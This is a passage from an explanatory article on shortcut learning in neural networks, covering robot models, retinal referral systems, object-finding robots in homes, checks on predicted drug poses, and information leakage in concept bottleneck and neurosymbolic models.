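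CLIP learned from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. Without any training on Waterbirds, the version that Zaazou and Thomas tested scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group. SigLIP 2, a newer network of the same kind, scored 50.9% on the worst group. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that in all four groups, patches of background matched the text more closely than patches of bird did. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's mistakes on a different set of animal photographs to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species, though researchers had previously blamed mainly the backgrounds.

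### Robots that follow the picture

Robot models that follow written instructions are a demanding test of pretraining, because developers build them on large vision-language models in the hope that they will inherit an understanding of language. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trained several of these models on two simulated tasks, each shown from its own camera angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. The researchers also tried a remedy called task scrubbing, which adds a small classifier to predict the task from the visual features and trains the visual part of the model to make that classifier fail. The instruction then becomes a more dependable source of information about the task than the visual features.

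| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Attempted the wrong task, swapped angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0 with scrubbing | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 with scrubbing | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with scrubbing | 74% | 73% | 0% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than the two π models, so size did not protect against the shortcut. General ability did not either, since SmolVLA often took the shortcut when the researchers rebuilt it around the vision-language model with the best average benchmark scores. Pretraining on robot movements was more useful. In a second simulator, SmolVLA never took the shortcut with this pretraining and always took it without. But a model can avoid the shortcut and still fail to follow the instruction. The unscrubbed SmolVLA completed only 10% of the tasks from the swapped angle.

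The training data were extreme, with only two tasks and a cue that never failed, so nothing in them favored following the words over the cue. A robot trained on many tasks in many rooms might do better. Tuning the remedy also requires knowing the shortcut, because the researchers chose its strength for each model by checking results on the swapped combinations. With π0.5, the model from one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

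### Later training and earlier layers

A model that has learned to ignore a cue can quickly learn to use it again. In the texture experiment, networks first trained on random textures followed a misleading texture in only 7% of test pictures. After one pass through data in which texture was a strong cue, they followed it in 83%, and after 48 passes they followed it in all of them. The same could happen when hospitals adapt a purchased model to their own patients, as Epic advised for its revised sepsis model. If the local data contain a shortcut, the model may relearn it even if the supplier had trained the model to ignore it. The networks in the experiment were small and the cue was very strong, so a large model with a weaker cue might change more slowly.

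A shortcut is also difficult to cut out of a network because no single layer contains it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of a network on images with a misleading cue and the others on clean images. On their version of Waterbirds, training only the last layer on clean images removed between 67% and 80% of the extra errors caused by the cue. This helps explain why last-layer retraining works so well, but the remaining errors came from earlier layers, which had lost some of the information about the birds. Training only the last layer on the misleading images caused almost no extra errors. The classifiers on fixed features did learn the texture shortcut, probably because the networks beneath them had not been trained to discard texture.

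The layers involved differed between datasets and network designs, so Tsoy and Konstantinov advise against a general rule for treating particular layers. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh act on many layers at once. They train a teacher network on a small, balanced set of scans, then train a student network on the full data while pushing its layers towards the teacher's predictions. In many of their tests, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Their method avoids labelling every scan for every shortcut, but someone still has to select the balanced set.

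### Training a model to look at the right region

Another approach uses people's knowledge of where the evidence lies. Developers mark the relevant region in each training image and add a penalty to the loss:

loss = error in the answer + λ · (influence of pixels outside the region)

The second term comes from a saliency map, and λ sets its weight. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this term changes a network's behaviour or only its saliency maps. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds with one of three added cues, which were a coloured patch in the corner, a match between the background and the label, and a tint over the whole image. They then measured accuracy on images in which these cues were random.

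Penalties on the saliency map made the explanations look better, increasing the clothing's share of the highlighted influence by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The largest improvement, up to 4.8 points, came from using the same outlines to train the network on images of the clothing alone. The researchers also checked what the networks relied on by showing them only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, especially with the corner patch and the strongest background cue. It worked less well with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is cut away.

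## What an exposed intermediate step makes possible

Nearly every remedy for shortcuts in an end-to-end model depends on someone suspecting the shortcut first. An intermediate step offers another way to find the problem, because a clinician can see that a tissue map is wrong without knowing what misled the network. The case for building systems around such steps rests on five premises:

1. End-to-end training lets models learn shortcuts.
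2. Ordinary held-out tests miss many of them.
3. People or programs can check an intermediate step that has a fixed meaning.
4. The final answer really depends on that step.
5. Working through the step costs no more accuracy than users can accept.

The hip-fracture and COVID-19 networks support the first two premises. The claim about checking requires that checks be possible and that they catch the errors that matter. Experiments on eye scans, household robots and drug molecules give some idea of how often checks catch these errors.

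### A new scanner at the eye hospital

De Fauw and colleagues split their referral system into two networks because retinal scans vary for two unrelated reasons. Scanners differ in how they image the same eye, and patients have different diseases. The segmentation network has to handle the variation between scanners, and the classification network the variation in disease.

They tested both designs on 997 patients, using later medical records to establish the correct referral. The modular system was wrong for 55 patients, or 5.5%, and the end-to-end network's error rate was also 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts, using only the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases.

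These scans and the training data all came from Topcon scanners. The team then tested the modular system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, which produces higher-contrast images, and it got 46.6% of the referrals wrong. The segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina, and the classification network received only these faulty maps as input.

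The failure was visible even to someone who didn't know the correct referrals. The system contains five copies of the segmentation network, trained from different starting weights. Their maps agreed wherever the image was clear on Topcon scans, but differed strongly on the Spectralis scans. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that a program could use such disagreement for automatic quality control, although they didn't measure how many wrong referrals it would have caught. They also built a viewer that shows clinicians the maps beside the scan. In one case, a cloudy eye had weakened the signal and some of the copies marked a hole in the retina that wasn't there, which a clinician could see in the maps and so discard the result.

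Copies of an end-to-end network can disagree too, and that would also be a warning. But a split between "urgent" and "routine" doesn't show which part of the scan the networks misread.

To repair the system, eye specialists marked tissues by hand on 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The team retrained the segmentation network on these slices and the original 877 scans, with separate input layers for each type of scanner, and left the classification network unchanged.

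| Scanner | Hand-marked training scans from it | Training scans from it with known referrals | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 | 14,884 | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Spectralis, before retraining | 0 | 0 | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| Spectralis, after retraining | 152 | 0 | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

The repair required little hand-marking, though somewhat more than the table suggests, because the team used another 112 hand-marked Spectralis scans to choose settings. With only 116 test patients, the true error rate after the repair could be from about 1% to 9%. A smaller trial with a third type of scanner was less successful. Retraining with six marked scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%, a difference of four scans out of 61.

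The classification network had never received a map made from a Spectralis scan, yet it did about as well with Spectralis maps as with Topcon maps. It therefore can't have relied much on traces specific to Topcon scanners, whereas the hip-fracture models relied heavily on the circumstances of the scan.

De Fauw and colleagues report results for the end-to-end network only on Topcon scans, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done better or worse than 46.6% on the new scanner, or how many new scans it would have needed for retraining. It might well have needed more than 152, because a referral contains much less information than a set of marked slices, but that is a guess. Their experiment shows that the modular design didn't prevent a failure on the new scanner, but made it visible and easy to repair.

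### Robots in six homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) made the comparison missing from the eye study. They sent a wheeled robot into six homes it had never been in and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions.

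The modular system works in four stages:

1. A network marks the objects in each camera image.
2. A depth camera measures how far away they are, and a program uses the distances to place them on a map of the home, seen from above and divided into five-centimetre squares.
3. A second network looks at the map and chooses where to search next.
4. A conventional planning program computes a path to that place.

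A variant called "classical" replaces the search network with a simple rule of going to the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end policy maps sensor data directly to commands such as "turn left". Each system made about ten attempts in each home.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

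The last row exaggerates the drop because its two figures belong to different policies. The team trained four end-to-end policies and tried them all in one real home, where the policy that had scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts. They chose the policy that did best there, with three successes, for testing in all six homes. Its success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the homes, which is still a large drop, while the modular system improved.

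The mapping stage kept the differences between simulated and real pictures from reaching the search network, which had trained only in simulation. Simulated pictures of rooms don't look much like photographs. An object-recognition network trained on simulated pictures scored 0.45 in simulation but 0.10 on real pictures, on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The modular system avoided this problem because its recognition network had learned from real photographs. Its search network received a map, and a couch occupies much the same squares on a map whether the room is real or simulated.

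The end-to-end policy used in the homes contained the same recognition network, but it also received the colour and depth images directly and had learned to interpret them in simulation. Adding a readable output was therefore not enough while the policy could still use the raw images. Gervet and colleagues didn't test an end-to-end policy that received the marked objects instead of the colour image. That test would show how much of the modular system's advantage came from restricting the input and how much from training the stages separately.

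The map also helped the researchers explain failures. The modular system failed six times in the real homes, and they traced five to the depth camera. Noise had closed a doorway on the map, for example, or a mirror had added a second bed. The sixth came from a poor choice of where to search. For the end-to-end policy's failures, they could only describe what the robot did, such as detecting a toilet and then driving back towards the living room.

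Newer work supports modular designs in general but doesn't show that they always perform better. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, concludes that modularity helps systems transfer from simulation to the real world. But *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained end-to-end policies in simulation to plan short routes around obstacles. The policies worked on real robots without further training and performed about as well in benchmarks as Nav2, a widely used modular navigation system. Avoiding an obstacle doesn't require recognising it as a couch, so the difference between simulated and real pictures probably matters less for that task. *NavDP* (2025) argues that end-to-end models adapt better to robots with different bodies.

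### Kinds of domain check

A tissue map and a floor plan can both be wrong, so someone has to decide how to test them. Most domain checks are of four kinds:

| Kind of check | Example | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and geometry | Reject a tissue map that puts the choroid, the layer behind the retina, in front of it | Fluid marked in the wrong place, with all the layers in order |
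| Physical law | Reject a predicted molecule whose shape would take an implausible amount of energy | A relaxed molecule in the wrong part of a protein |
| Agreement between sensors or models | Compare the five tissue maps | A mistake that all five networks make |
| Human review | A clinician compares the map with the scan | A mistake that the clinician would also make |

Programs can apply geometric checks to every case with very little computation, and these checks can reject some shortcuts that nobody had anticipated. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes policies that exploit flaws in a simulator by taking routes through space that a real robot couldn't cross. If the map is right, a program that compares the planned route with it would reject such a route, much as the safety layer in Waymo's cars rejects dangerous paths.

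Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody has written a rule for, but they are slow and don't always agree. The eye hospital's eight experts gave the same answer in only 63.5% of cases, even when they had the patients' notes. Very few fields have checks as complete as the proof checkers used in mathematics, which test every step of an argument.

### How much a check reduces errors

In an invented example, a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A check flags 80% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones, and users accept every case it doesn't flag. A weaker check also flags 5% of the right cases but only 10% of the wrong ones.

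| | Check that catches 80% of errors | Check that catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong cases accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Right cases flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Right cases accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 20/875 = 2.3% | 90/945 = 9.5% |

In general, if e is the system's error rate, s the share of wrong cases that the check flags and f the share of right cases that it flags, then

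error rate among accepted cases = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If s equals f, this reduces to e, so a check that flags right and wrong cases equally often achieves nothing.

The two columns could describe the same check applied to different kinds of errors. A geometric test might catch 80% of crude errors, such as retinal layers in an impossible order, but only 10% of errors that look plausible. If 40 of the 100 errors are crude and 60 are plausible, the test catches 32 + 6 = 38 of them, and 6.8% of the accepted cases are wrong. Developers who measure a check mainly on crude errors will therefore overestimate how well it protects users.

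A weak check also wastes reviewers' time. Only 18% of the cases it flags are wrong, compared with 64% for the strong check, so staff may stop taking the flags seriously.

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each check catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 of the 100 errors pass both. The error rate among accepted cases then falls to 0.5%, but the number of correct cases flagged roughly doubles, to 88. If both checks miss the same 20 errors, the second one doesn't reduce the number that get through.

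### Checking predicted drug structures

Drug design has some of the best evidence on what physical checks catch. Designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Docking programs predict its pose, meaning the position of every atom. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if it lies within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of the pose found by experiment, measured by the root-mean-square distance over its n atoms:

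RMSD = √[(1/n) Σᵢ |predicted positionᵢ − true positionᵢ|²]

A bond between two carbon atoms is only about 1.5 Å long, so a pose can meet this standard even if its atoms are in an impossible arrangement. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, presented a program that tests for this. A pose is a final output and not an intermediate step, but a program can check it, as with a car's planned path. These are some of the tests:

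| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The bonds and the left- or right-handed form match the intended molecule |
| Bond lengths | No more than 25% outside the expected limits |
| Flat rings | Atoms of an aromatic ring lie within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Energy | At most 100 times the average of 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule |
| Distance from the protein | More than 0.75 times the sum of the two atoms' radii |
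| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |

The researchers set the limits loosely enough that nearly all the experimental structures pass, which keeps false alarms rare.

They then tested five deep-learning programs and two conventional ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 well-known complexes of a protein and a ligand. The learned programs had trained on most of these. The table shows some of the results:

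| Program | Right position | Right position and passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |
| DiffDock (learned) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (learned) | 59% | 5.9% |
| Uni-Mol (learned) | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first when programs were judged by position alone, but it fell behind both conventional programs when poses also had to be physically possible. When Buttenschoen and colleagues used a physics program to adjust each ligand to lower its energy, many of the learned programs' poses became valid.

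The checks didn't show how poorly the learned programs would do on unfamiliar proteins. On 308 newer complexes, DiffDock put only 38% of ligands in the right position, according to *TEMPL*, and Buttenschoen and colleagues found that 12% also passed the tests. DiffDock still produced more physically valid poses than the other learned programs, but most of its ligands were in the wrong place.

### When errors become plausible

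Newer models, called co-folding models, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. They are far more accurate and produce fewer impossible poses. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite a success rate of about 81% for AlphaFold 3 on a later version of the PoseBusters set, against 38% for DiffDock. *Pearl* (2025) reports a success rate on that benchmark of 85.1% by position alone and 84.7% when poses must also pass the physical tests, counting the best of five poses. The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of molecule. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, which covers fats and related molecules, most AI methods still scored below AutoDock Vina on unfamiliar complexes when the poses had to be valid.

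Tests of physical validity become less useful for finding errors as more of a model's poses pass them. If nearly all of Pearl's poses are physically possible, then nearly all of its wrong poses are too, and the tests can't detect them.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They compared the model Boltz-1 with Boltz-1x, a version that uses physical rules to steer each pose while generating it. Boltz-1x passed more of the PoseBusters tests but didn't put ligands in the right place any more often. In terms of the invented example, steering turned crude errors into plausible ones, so the same check would catch fewer of them.

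Their study covered 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the complexes became less like the training examples, but physical validity hardly changed. Among correctly placed ligands, about 67% passed the physical validity tests in unfamiliar complexes and 72% in familiar ones, a difference within the margin of error. Passing the tests therefore gives a chemist almost no indication of whether a complex is unlike the training examples.

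Masters and colleagues deliberately caused models to make plausible errors. ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, fits into a pocket in the protein CDK2. The researchers replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the positive charges that held the negatively charged ATP in place. Four co-folding models still put ATP in the same position, with no obvious collisions. When the researchers disrupted the pockets of 285 complexes in various ways, AlphaFold 3 kept the old pose in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. The models seem to use a shortcut, identifying the protein from the rest of its sequence and placing the ligand where it was in similar training examples.

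The PoseBusters tests are poorly suited to catching this error, because an empty pocket leaves room for the ligand. A test of whether anything in the pocket attracts the ligand would be more likely to catch it. In another version of the experiment, the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, and several models then produced overlapping atoms, which the PoseBusters distance test is designed to catch. Whether a check catches the same mistake can therefore depend on how the input was changed.

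Checks also become less useful when developers use them as targets. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes a drug-design system in which the share of PoseBusters tests passed can count towards the score that the design program maximises. This can favour molecules that pass the tests, whether or not they would bind to the protein. *Pyrite* (2026) reports a related problem with selection. The study generated up to 120 poses per complex and kept the 25 with the best physics-based energy scores. Among those 25, a better score could even go with a worse pose, so the score no longer helped to choose between them.

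A pose can also pass a test because the information the test needs is missing. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) ran 22 PoseBusters tests on a section of each protein that contained no water or cofactors (helper molecules). Six of the tests check for collisions with water or cofactors, so every pose passed them automatically.

### Agreement among repeated predictions

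Agreement can catch some of the errors that pass physical tests. Co-folding models start from random noise, so repeated runs can give different poses. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined sets of 25 poses from each of seven models. For every pose in a set, they measured the distance d to each of its three nearest neighbours, treating anything above 2 Å as 2 Å. Their score for the set is

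agreement = 1 − average of min(d, 2 Å) / 2 Å.

It is 1 if all the poses are identical and 0 if none has a neighbour within 2 Å.

The researchers discarded physically impossible poses, selected the remaining pose with the highest confidence score from the model, and tested whether agreement predicted that this pose was correct. The agreement score had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the model's own confidence. The selected pose was correct in 96.1% of the tenth of sets with the highest agreement and in 5.8% of the tenth with the lowest. Every selected pose had already passed the physical tests, so agreement distinguished correct poses from incorrect ones that looked plausible.

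Agreement was also a better guide than similarity to the training data to whether a pose was correct. Of 205 selected poses with high agreement but an unfamiliar complex, 82% were correct, compared with 31% of 212 with low agreement but a familiar complex.

Broster and colleagues warn that a model can also predict the same wrong pose every time. Comparing different models may not solve this, because they may share a shortcut. Three of the four models that Masters and colleagues tested have very similar designs, and all four put ATP in the same place after its pocket was gone.

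## When the exposed step does not carry the decision

Checking an intermediate step protects users only if the final answer depends on that step and its label describes it accurately. The eye hospital's system largely meets both conditions, but many other systems with readable steps meet them less reliably. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named properties and then compute the answer from those predictions.

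### Predicting concepts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to build such a model. Developers take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to output one number per concept, and train each number to match people's labels for that concept. If g turns an image x into concept predictions and f turns those predictions into an answer, the model computes f(g(x)).

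The team tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model takes a knee X-ray, predicts ten clinical properties, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then grades arthritis from 0 to 3. In the second, it takes a photograph of a bird, predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then names one of 200 species. The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images that is now the standard test for these models.

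Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

- **Independently:** g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict answers from people's concept labels.
- **Sequentially:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- **Jointly:** both learn at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

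With λ at zero, joint training produces an ordinary end-to-end network.

Because f receives only the concepts, a person can correct one of them and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its concept scores had diverged from the labels and f had learned to use those scores.

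### Birds on changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck reduces reliance on a shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. For example, cuckoos shown only on forest paths in training might appear in coffee shops in the test.

| Model | Wrong species on changed backgrounds |
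|---|---|
| End-to-end | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 49.6% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 48.2% |

The bottleneck helped because many species share each concept. Birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds, so the background predicted black wings less well than it predicted the species.

Even so, the bottleneck models got nearly half the birds wrong, compared with 20% to 24% on the original photographs. The concept labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so in training a network could get all the concepts right by identifying the species from the scene and outputting that species' labels. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing, and that an arbitrary list of concepts might not help.

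### How a score of 0.73 can reveal the species

Leakage is information about the answer that passes through an intermediate step without being part of the step's stated meaning. Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common species using a single concept, "curved beak":

| Species | True beak | Model's score for "curved beak" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curved | 0.73 | Yes |
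| B | Curved | 0.91 | Yes |
| C | Straight | 0.08 | No |
| D | Straight | 0.31 | No |

The rounded scores are all correct, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. Knowing whether the beak is curved narrows the species to two, so a model that used only this fact would be right half the time. The exact score distinguishes all four species, so it provides two bits of information about the species, compared with one bit from the true concept.

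A person would probably read 0.73 as moderate confidence that the beak is curved, but the final stage maps it to species A. If the person sees a curved beak in the photograph and correctly raises the score to 1, the answer may change from species A, which was right, to species B, whose usual score is closer to 1.

Joint training can reward such scores. Under log-loss, scoring a concept that is present at 0.73 instead of 0.99 raises the concept loss by about 0.30. With λ = 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for the birds, this increase adds only 0.003 to the total loss. Telling species A from species B can lower the loss on the answer by up to 0.69.

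Researchers have demonstrated leakage with concepts that should be useless for predicting the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even, on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The exact scores predicted the answer better than yes-or-no versions did. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) built artificial datasets in which the concepts reveal nothing about the class. A model that passed on exact scores was still highly accurate, but rounding the scores reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing.

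### An audit of the bird benchmark

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify bird species using only the true concepts, which are the attributes a person had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models score over 70%.

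The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because only one online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label loses. But the gap is large enough to question where the other correct answers come from.

Most studies follow Koh and colleagues in replacing the labels that workers recorded for each photograph with a majority vote for each species. The two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases because, for example, a bird's legs may be out of view, or males and females may differ in colour. A network that reproduced the workers' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The standard models that Saralajew and colleagues trained scored about 95%. To do so, they had to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

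The team then trained a simple classifier to name the species from a model's concept scores alone. If the classifier does much worse than the model, the model is probably using information outside those scores.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% |
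| Concept embedding model, individual labels | 67.5% | 52.2% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a score and a list of numbers, and its final stage uses the lists. When the simple classifier was given these lists in the last case, its accuracy rose to 68.6%, so the lists contained the missing information. The smaller gap for the standard model may only reflect differences in how the two classifiers learned.

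**A restricted view.** Concepts such as "red wing" concern one part of the bird, but an ordinary network can use the whole picture to predict them. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks that compute each concept score from a single small patch:

| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
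| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contained about as much information about the species as the true concepts do. Much of the information in the ordinary network's scores therefore seems to come from outside the relevant part of the bird. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ in other ways and very small patches can't show shapes or patterns. Joint training raised the 33-pixel network's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

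Small patches also let the researchers trace each score to the part of the photograph that produced it. In the network trained on species labels, the score peaked near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network predicted wing, body and tail attributes mostly from the head, which is a good guide to the species and so to all its labels. Training on individual labels changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but the score still peaked in the right place for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

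Finally, the team blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone checking the scores would have seen almost no sign of why the prediction changed.

The audit covers a single dataset, whose species-wide labels encourage this behaviour. Labelling concepts separately in every image, as radiologists did for the knees, should make a network less likely to infer them from the final answer. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) had already reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

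### Bypassing a step and reaching it by a shortcut

The audit found two different faults, which require different tests:

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer bypasses the step | The final stage uses lists of numbers that the user never sees | Try to reproduce the model's accuracy from the exposed scores alone |
| The model reaches the step by a shortcut | The final stage uses the tail score, but the network computed it from the head | Hide the tail and see whether the score changes |

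Even with every bypass closed, a model can compute its tail score from the bird's head. A reviewer who compares that score with the photograph will usually find it correct, because most birds with that head have that tail. The score will be wrong for an unusual bird, such as one with different plumage. A held-out test of concept accuracy can therefore miss the shortcut, just as a held-out test of the answer can.

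In an extreme form of bypass, the concepts' names make no difference. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined recent models that compute concept scores by multiplying image features by a matrix W₁ and compute the answer by multiplying the scores by another matrix, W₂. Two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

answer scores = W₂(W₁ · features) = (W₂W₁) · features

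With enough concepts, the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still correctly classified more than 85% of photographs from 100 everyday categories. To fix this, the researchers add a non-linear layer before the concept scores, so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy.

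### Right answers from wrong symbols

In a neurosymbolic system, a network turns an image into symbols, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a program derives the answer from those symbols using logical rules that anyone can read. But developers often label only the final answers, so the network has to learn the symbols from those labels.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can make correct decisions from wrong intermediate concepts. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should. Developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance treats pedestrians in the road as red lights and drives on.

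They call this a reasoning shortcut: the model fits the training answers as well as any model could, but its symbols don't have their intended meanings. More examples of the same task don't help, as a simple count shows:

| True situation | Correct action | Symbols that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
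| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |

There are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign symbols to the four situations so that the car always acts correctly, and only one of them is the intended one. In general, Marconato and colleagues count every assignment α for which

rule(α(s)) = rule(s) for every situation s in the training data.

Training on a second task can rule out some of these assignments. If the same network also has to work in the ambulance, it must correctly report a red light when there is no pedestrian, and report "pedestrian" whenever one is present. Four assignments remain, and the three wrong ones are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

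The number of ways to assign symbols to inputs and still always get the right answer grows quickly. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) used a task in which the answer is whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Each of the eight possible inputs can be assigned any of the four bit combinations that give its answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 assignments always give the right answer. Requiring the symbols to contain enough information to reconstruct the input reduces this to 576. The trained model learned a wrong assignment both with and without this requirement.

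*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy their constraints trivially, especially when the constraints replace most of the labels. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian cannot break the constraint "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

Reasoning shortcuts undermine even formal proofs. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that engineers may want to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians. Such a proof is about the symbol "pedestrian", so it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people in the road if the network uses that symbol for something else.

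The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols themselves. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings of the symbols. A few labels can be enough to remove the ambiguity, but in the worst case people must label every ambiguous symbol. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of rules.

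### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. If nobody has listed "scales", for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile. Leakage can supply the missing information. The paper calls it benign if two things are both true: the representation contains whatever the concepts leave out about the answer, and the information about each listed concept is in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept.

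To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird concepts. A strict bottleneck model named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. An extra training loss, which measured the error in the answer when all the concepts had their true values, kept this model responsive to corrections.

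The leaky model also used the named concepts much as the strict one did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random seeds. When trained without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

This is good evidence that people can correct a leaky model's concepts to some effect. But the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy came through unnamed numbers that nobody can check against the photograph. A misleading background could affect the answer through the same numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to rule them out. That is a serious omission for developers who chose a bottleneck to prevent shortcuts. Saralajew and colleagues agree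 that some leakage can be harmless, but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

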